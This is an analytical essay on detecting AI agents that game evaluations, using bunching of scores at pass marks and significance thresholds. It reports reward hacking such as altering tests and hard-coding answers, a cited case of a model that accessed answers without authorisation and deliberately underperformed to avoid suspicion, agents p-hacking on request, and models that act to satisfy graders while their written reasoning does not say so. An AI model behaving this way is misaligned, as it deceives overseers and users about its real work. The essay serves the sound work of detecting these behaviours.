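An agent can also raise its score without doing the task. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists ways coding agents do this, including changing the tests and writing code that works only for the inputs in the visible tests. Suppose a task has 20 tests and an agent's program passes 14. Hard-coding the expected answers to two more brings the score to exactly 0.80. If agents do this mainly when they are one or two tests short, scores will pile up at the pass mark and leave a gap just below it, the same pattern that earnings management produces.

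Many kinds of cheating would not make scores bunch just past the pass mark. An agent that rewrites the checking code can get full marks as easily as 0.80. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic report of a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A smooth histogram at the pass mark is therefore weak evidence that a system is honest.

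### Tests that separate the causes

The analyst can learn something from the shape of the histogram, but much more from changing one part of the process and running it again.

| Cause | Likely shape | What should happen in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards only passing | Broad hump above the mark | The hump stays put when the mark changes after training |
| The agent stops when it passes | Pile just past the mark, without a gap below if tries are limited | The pile disappears if every agent makes a fixed number of revisions |
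| Someone keeps only passing attempts | Nothing below the mark | The jump disappears when the discarded attempts return |
| The grader rounds up | Pile at the mark and a gap below | The pile disappears when a grader who doesn't know the mark scores the same outputs |
| The agent alters its output to pass | Pile at the mark and a gap below, or full marks | Scores drop on tests the agent never saw |

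An analyst could set the pass mark at 0.70 for a random half of the tasks and leave it at 0.80 for the rest. If the pile-up moves to 0.70 on the first half, something in the process responds to the mark. The Regents exams provide a natural example, because bunching at 55 faded as that score stopped counting towards graduation for most students.

An investigator has to change the pass mark in one place at a time to find out which part of the system causes the bunching. The same number may appear in the agent's instructions, the rule that ends the loop, the grader's instructions and the filter that discards failures. If the mark is 0.70 in the instructions but the loop ends at 0.80, bunching at 0.80 probably comes from the loop.

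Results at a single threshold can make models appear to follow it when they don't. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told models to answer a question only if their chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

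**Hiding the mark.** If the analyst deletes the mark from the agent's instructions but leaves the loop unchanged, an agent that pads its score to reach 0.80 no longer knows how much padding it needs. It may still guess the mark, because 0.80 is a common one, or infer it from which attempts the grader rejects.

Another weakness of changing the instructions, as Højmark and colleagues point out, is that a capable model may recognise a stated preference as a test and do what the evaluator seems to want. They instead trained two copies of a model on invented documents that implied opposite things about what the grader rewards, then compared how the copies behaved. An analyst could adapt this by training one copy on documents that imply a pass mark of 0.70 and the other on documents that imply 0.80. She would need access to train the model, which outsiders often lack.

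**Removing the score.** In the stopping example, suppose each agent makes exactly 12 revisions and never sees a score. Final scores average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so about half the agents fail and there is no jump at the mark. But the pile-up would also disappear if the agents had been dishonestly padding their output until it passed. The test therefore shows that the pile-up depends on feedback, but not whether the agents used that feedback honestly.

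Zhao and colleagues gave agents visible tests that check each feature of a program separately, and hid other tests that check the same features in combination. They define the reward hacking gap as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones. They treat any positive gap as a sign of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended task.

Khalifa and colleagues are more cautious, because ordinary mistakes can also produce a program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones. Their caution seems right, since luck alone can create a gap between visible and hidden scores. Suppose a program would pass 75% of all possible tests, and the grader picks 20 at random and requires 16 passes. The program has a 41% chance of passing. When it passes, it scores 84% on average, but it would still average only 75% on new tests. An analyst who looked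 only at passing programs would find a nine-point gap even without cheating, but she can remove this effect by including the programs that failed.

An investigator should also look at what the agent did. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) notes that the gap measures differences in test outcomes, whereas she can observe hard-coded answers and altered tests directly. In Countdown-Code, an agent can cheat only by changing the test file or the numbers in the puzzle, so comparing the files before and after the agent's run is enough to detect cheating.

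### When aiming at the mark is what the user wanted

The effects of an ordinary malfunction don't depend on where the pass mark is. A bug that misreads dates will spoil some programs more than others, but a pass mark of 0.80 won't limit the damage. A jump at zero profit is suspicious for the same reason, but the reasoning is stronger here because the analyst can move the mark and see whether the cluster of scores moves with it. Until she does, the cluster could be a coincidence. For example, if four of the 20 tests need a feature that the agent can't build, many programs will score exactly 0.80 wherever the mark is.

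If the pile-up moves when the pass mark moves, the analyst has good evidence of targeting, but the user may have asked for targeting. Suppose a user asks for a Lighthouse score of at least 90. One agent compresses the page's images, reaches 91 and stops. Another makes the page detect Lighthouse and show it an almost empty version, which also scores 91. Both agents aimed at 90, and both would have stopped sooner if the user had asked for 80. The analyst can tell them apart by opening each page in an ordinary browser.

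An agent that does honest work but stops early is harder to judge. Suppose the user wanted the fastest page possible and gave 90 only as a minimum, and the agent stopped at 91 with three tries left. It followed the instruction as written, though not as the user meant it. If it then reported that it couldn't make the page any faster, the report was false even though the score was genuine.

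## What experiments show about AI systems and thresholds

The threshold with the best data on AI behaviour is statistical significance. Researchers who estimate an effect usually calculate a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as theirs if there were no effect, and call the result significant if p is below 0.05. Analysts can defend many different choices about which data to include and what to control for, so someone who wants a significant result can try several versions of the analysis and report one that is significant, which is called p-hacking.

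Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2020) found in *Methods Matter* that published results in economics bunch just past the 5% significance level. The bunching mostly appeared in studies that used instrumental variables, with comparatively little in regression discontinuity studies. Either p-hacking or journals' rejection of insignificant results could cause it. Experiments with AI agents can remove the second explanation by counting every result, and can use data that contain no effect to find.

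### When a search for significance leaves a jump

P-hacking doesn't always produce bunching. Suppose 1,000 researchers study effects that don't exist, and each can run up to ten independent analyses. The table shows how many of the p-values they report fall on either side of 0.05.

| What each researcher reports | 0.03–0.04 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.05–0.06 | 0.06–0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first analysis | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
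| The first significant analysis, or the last one if none is significant | 80 | 80 | 6 | 6 |
| The most significant of ten | 73 | 66 | 60 | 55 |

Both kinds of search produce about 400 significant results, compared with 50 for honest researchers. But only the researchers who stop at the first success leave a jump at 0.05. A test for bunching would miss those who report the best of ten, even though they do just as much damage.

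Real analyses of one dataset overlap, so their results aren't independent, but searching through them still often finds a significant result. *p-hacking-skills*, a software package for studying p-hacking, includes artificial data with no true effect and 25,920 defensible ways to analyse them. Only 1,268 of these analyses (4.9%) give a significant result. Yet a search that changes one choice at a time and stops once p is below 0.05 succeeds on 64% of such datasets after about 25 analyses, which an agent can run in seconds.

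### Agents that refused one request and accepted another

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would search in this way. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex the data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. Balani and Panda (2026) explain in *Reporting Under Pressure* that the eight prompts combined two descriptions of the research with four levels of pressure for a significant result. There were 640 sessions, enough for ten per combination of agent, study and prompt.

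Under ordinary prompts, the agents' estimates stayed stable. When asked outright for significant results, both agents refused and called it misconduct, and their estimates still didn't change. But both complied when asked for an upper bound on the effect, to be found by trying alternative approaches and reporting the most significant one. According to *p-hacking-skills*, they wrote loops that ran through many combinations of settings and ranked the results by significance. Balani and Panda add that the estimates grew most where the research design left the most room for choice.

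The agents analysed the same data under every prompt, so neither a real effect nor selective publication can explain why the estimates grew under one prompt and not under others. The results also count against a general habit of chasing significance, which should have appeared under the ordinary prompts too. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) cites this experiment and another as evidence that AI systems p-hack without human direction. That seems to be a misreading, because the agents searched after a prompt had told them to.

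The estimates moved towards significance, but this isn't evidence of bunching. An agent that reports its most significant result produces p-values that run smoothly through 0.05, like those of the researchers in the last row of the table. Neither Balani and Panda nor *p-hacking-skills* reports how far the estimates moved or how many p-values fell just below 0.05.

It is also debatable whether the agents did anything wrong by searching. The documentation for *p-hacking-skills* recommends that an agent accept such a request, calculate the upper bound, and state that it is the largest result of a search, so the reader can discount it. The harm comes from presenting that result as though it came from the only analysis, much as a lenient provision does more harm when the company does not disclose the change of estimate.

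### Steering an agent with a belief

A user can influence an analysis without asking for a particular result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents a short paragraph stating a belief, such as support for or opposition to immigration, and told them all to analyse the data rigorously. One question was whether immigration changes public support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 as its final result.

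Agents with opposite beliefs reported effects that differed by 0.020 on average, which is 72% of the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same survey. The agents' results were nearly identical in the first round. The gap grew as the agents saw results and decided what to try next, and it widened again when each agent picked its final result.

Miao and colleagues then shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with people's attitudes. A gap of 0.008 remained, which must have come from the agents' choices. The researchers probably didn't cause it by selecting which reports to keep, either. Across this and three other questions, they dropped only the 23 of 160 reports that failed a check for serious errors, and agents on either side of a question failed about equally often.

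These agents don't seem to have been aiming at the significance threshold. A belief shifted their results in one direction, and nothing made them stop at the threshold. The gap between the two groups' z-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error) averaged 5.7, compared with 0.6 for the human teams. If the groups were equally far from zero, each would average 2.85 in its preferred direction, above the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

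Miao and colleagues also propose a way to detect selective reporting. They have AI agents run many plausible analyses of the same data and calculate the share with results at least as extreme as the published one. They call this share the m-value. Of the human analyses of immigration, 13.5% were in the most extreme 5% of the agents' distribution. Without selective reporting, the figure should be about 5%, provided that the agents choose analyses as unbiased humans would.

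The distribution of the agents' results is a counterfactual, like the smooth curve in a bunching test, and there is some reason to doubt it. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on the same immigration question. They found that 76.8% of Claude Code's estimates were not significant, compared with 58.5% of those from a sample of human teams. If agents tend to produce results closer to zero than human teams do, some ordinary human results will look extreme by comparison.

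Alizadeh and colleagues also told the agents that the researcher opposed immigration. The agents changed their methods, but their estimates and conclusions stayed about the same, which seems to contradict the findings of Miao and colleagues. However, the two experiments used different models and measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues looked at all the estimates from a run, whereas Miao and colleagues made each agent choose one from 100, so its belief could also affect which estimate it chose. Miao and colleagues also compared two opposite beliefs, which should produce a larger gap than comparing one belief with none.

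### The same estimates with a different verdict

Alizadeh and colleagues found one prompt that had a large effect. When they told Claude Code to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, while the estimates hardly changed. The agent mostly reached these verdicts by leaving out its rule for what counts as support, rather than by loosening the rule to require, for example, three significant estimates out of six instead of four. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, reports that the same prompt had little effect on Codex.

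Because the estimates did not change, a histogram of them would look normal even if nine in ten conclusions were unsupported. This is like a company reporting its loss accurately but describing the year as a success. An analyst can catch this only by comparing the stated conclusion with the numbers.

Balani and Panda tested this last step separately by giving a model finished statistical summaries, so that it had no estimates to adjust. They tried four kinds of instruction on each of four kinds of data, collected 30 responses for each combination, and used another model to judge whether each response drew the right conclusion.

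| Data in the summary | Wrong conclusions, neutral request | Wrong conclusions, told to search for significance | Wrong conclusions, told to be brutally critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| An apparent effect with another cause | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, large sample | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| No clear effect, small sample | 3% | 100% | 70% |

Most of the responses behind the 100% said confidently that there was no effect when the sample was too small to tell, which is an error but not p-hacking. It was much easier to persuade the model to dismiss a real effect than to claim a false one. The judge found only five of all 480 responses that made a result sound better than it was.

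The wrong conclusions are less concentrated than Balani and Panda suggest. They say that two cells of their design account for nearly all of them, but their percentages imply that those cells contain 59 of the 88. Another 21 came from critical instructions applied to the small sample.

None of the summaries came close to the significance threshold. The p-value for the main effect was far below 0.001 where the effect was real, and 0.418 or higher in the other three. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model is more willing to stretch a conclusion when p is 0.06 than when it is 0.40. To test this, a researcher could give a model summaries that are identical except for p-values of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, and look for a sudden change in its conclusions at 0.05. The researcher could then tell the model that its field uses a threshold of 0.01 and see whether the change moves.

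More capable models may not be safer. In *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026), Allen and Peterson gave 14 models artificial data on hospital prices before and after a merger, with a known correct answer built in. The models that were most accurate under neutral instructions were often the ones whose conclusions shifted most when the prompt hinted at a preferred result. This may be partly arithmetic, because a model that is right 90% of the time has more accuracy to lose than one that is right 30% of the time. The finding still matters to anyone who chooses a model by its benchmark scores, because those scores come from neutral instructions.

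### People who tune the settings

Sometimes a model's outputs cross a threshold because a person kept adjusting the model until they did. Thomas and colleagues studied this with two tasks in which there was no real effect to find. In one, models had to identify which peer reviews were written by AI, although all the reviews dated from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and had to pick the day with fewer calories, which was the second day in about half the pairs.

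Thomas and colleagues tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a combination as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. Successful hacks failed on the next model released 73.9% of the time for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. In a preregistered follow-up, six of seven successful hacks failed on the next model.

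Chance could explain much of the result for the diaries. A model that guessed at random would pick the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time, so a hack that succeeded by luck would fail on the next model about 69% of the time. Thomas and colleagues chose a low threshold deliberately, and they also report results for other thresholds. They advise committing to a method and then running it on a model that doesn't exist yet. This works whether or not chance explains the result, because a p-hacker who relies on luck can't control how the next model's results turn out.

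Reporting only the successful combination creates a jump, just as keeping only the attempts that pass a grader does. An investigator should therefore ask for the discarded runs before attributing the jump to the model.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A histogram shows where outputs ended up, but an investigator has to infer whether the grader's standards are the reason. A July 2026 experiment by Højmark and colleagues tested this more directly by training copies of a model on invented documents. One set of documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

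The experiments used two checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through training. Both came from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without any safety training.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

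Each percentage is based on about 300 attempts, which gives 95% intervals for the differences of roughly 9 to 23 points and 73 to 83 points. These intervals account for chance in the attempts but not for variation between training runs, so the uncertainty in the early result is larger than its interval shows.

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it was trained on any documents, so nearly all of the change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced the rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect this happened because both sets drew attention to honesty.

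This design excludes several innocent causes of bunching. If training had left the model with a fixed habit of finishing tasks, both copies would have broken their promises equally often. A lenient grader can't explain the difference, because the experiment measured what the model did, not its score. Selection can't explain it either, because the rates cover all attempts. Obedience to the company's leaders would have produced the opposite pattern, because the leaders' preference in the documents was always the opposite of the grader's.

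Højmark and colleagues used 14 coding evaluations, based on preferences about programming style, to test whether the model had become more willing to follow any authority described in its documents. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other.

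They also applied the method to another model, gpt-oss-120b, and to a version of it that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's supposed preference was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the version trained to cheat. This suggests that the method detects the tendency it is meant to measure, and that learning to cheat can make a model more attentive to graders generally.

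Reading a model's written reasoning would not reveal all of this behaviour. On the evaluations designed to reveal the behaviour, the two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of attempts but acted to satisfy it in 39% to 42%.

This is good evidence that a model's behaviour can depend on what it thinks a grader rewards, but it isn't evidence about pass marks, because the model chose between two actions and didn't aim at a number. A model that cares about its grader's approval might try for the highest possible score, which would leave no pile-up at 0.80. The checkpoints also lacked the safety training that released models normally receive, so the 87% shouldn't be taken as a rate for those models.

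### Scores held below a ceiling

Sometimes a high score is undesirable, as when a company's high M-score would attract an investigation. Bunching should then appear in reverse, with too many scores just below the threshold and too few just above it.

In the Anthropic case that Højmark and colleagues cite, a model submitted a deliberately worse solution to avoid suspicion. This shows that an AI system can hold its score down, but a single case gives no distribution of scores to test. The evidence came from the model's own explanation, and no one could have recognised the behaviour from the score, since honest models often fall short of perfection.

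Repeated tests can distinguish the two. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60% of a certain kind of question and is penalized for scoring above 10 out of 20. An honest attempt would score 10 or lower about 24% of the time, so one low score is weak evidence that the model held back. The chance that ten honest attempts would all score 10 or lower is less than one in a million.

However, the investigator may have overestimated the model's ability, so she should also run the test without the ceiling. If the model gets 60% of 200 questions right without a ceiling and 48% of 200 similar questions right with one, the difference is about 2.4 standard errors. That would be reasonable evidence that the ceiling affected the score. It would not show why, since the model might have been following an instruction to stay below the ceiling.

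### Looking for the jump itself

These experiments record whether agents searched, what they estimated, what they concluded and whom they tried to please. An accounting researcher would also want a histogram of a particular AI system's scores around a pass mark, with a test for a jump. Without that histogram, the results above can't establish that the system's scores bunch at the mark.

Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026) describes 651 papers that AI agents wrote without human guidance for the Social Catalyst Lab's APE project. The papers use real data to estimate the effects of programs. An analyst could test for bunching at the threshold for statistical significance by plotting the z-statistic of each paper's main result and checking for a jump at 1.96. Journals' preferences couldn't have caused a jump, because all 651 papers would be included.

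The sample of 651 results would be small for this test. Suppose that, without p-hacking, 40 results would fall in each of the bins around 1.96. The agents would have to move about ten results from just below the threshold to just above it before the standardised difference had an even chance of detecting the shortage. The test would probably miss p-hacking that affected one near miss in ten, and it would also miss agents that always reported their most significant result. To detect those agents, the analyst would need the record of every analysis they ran.
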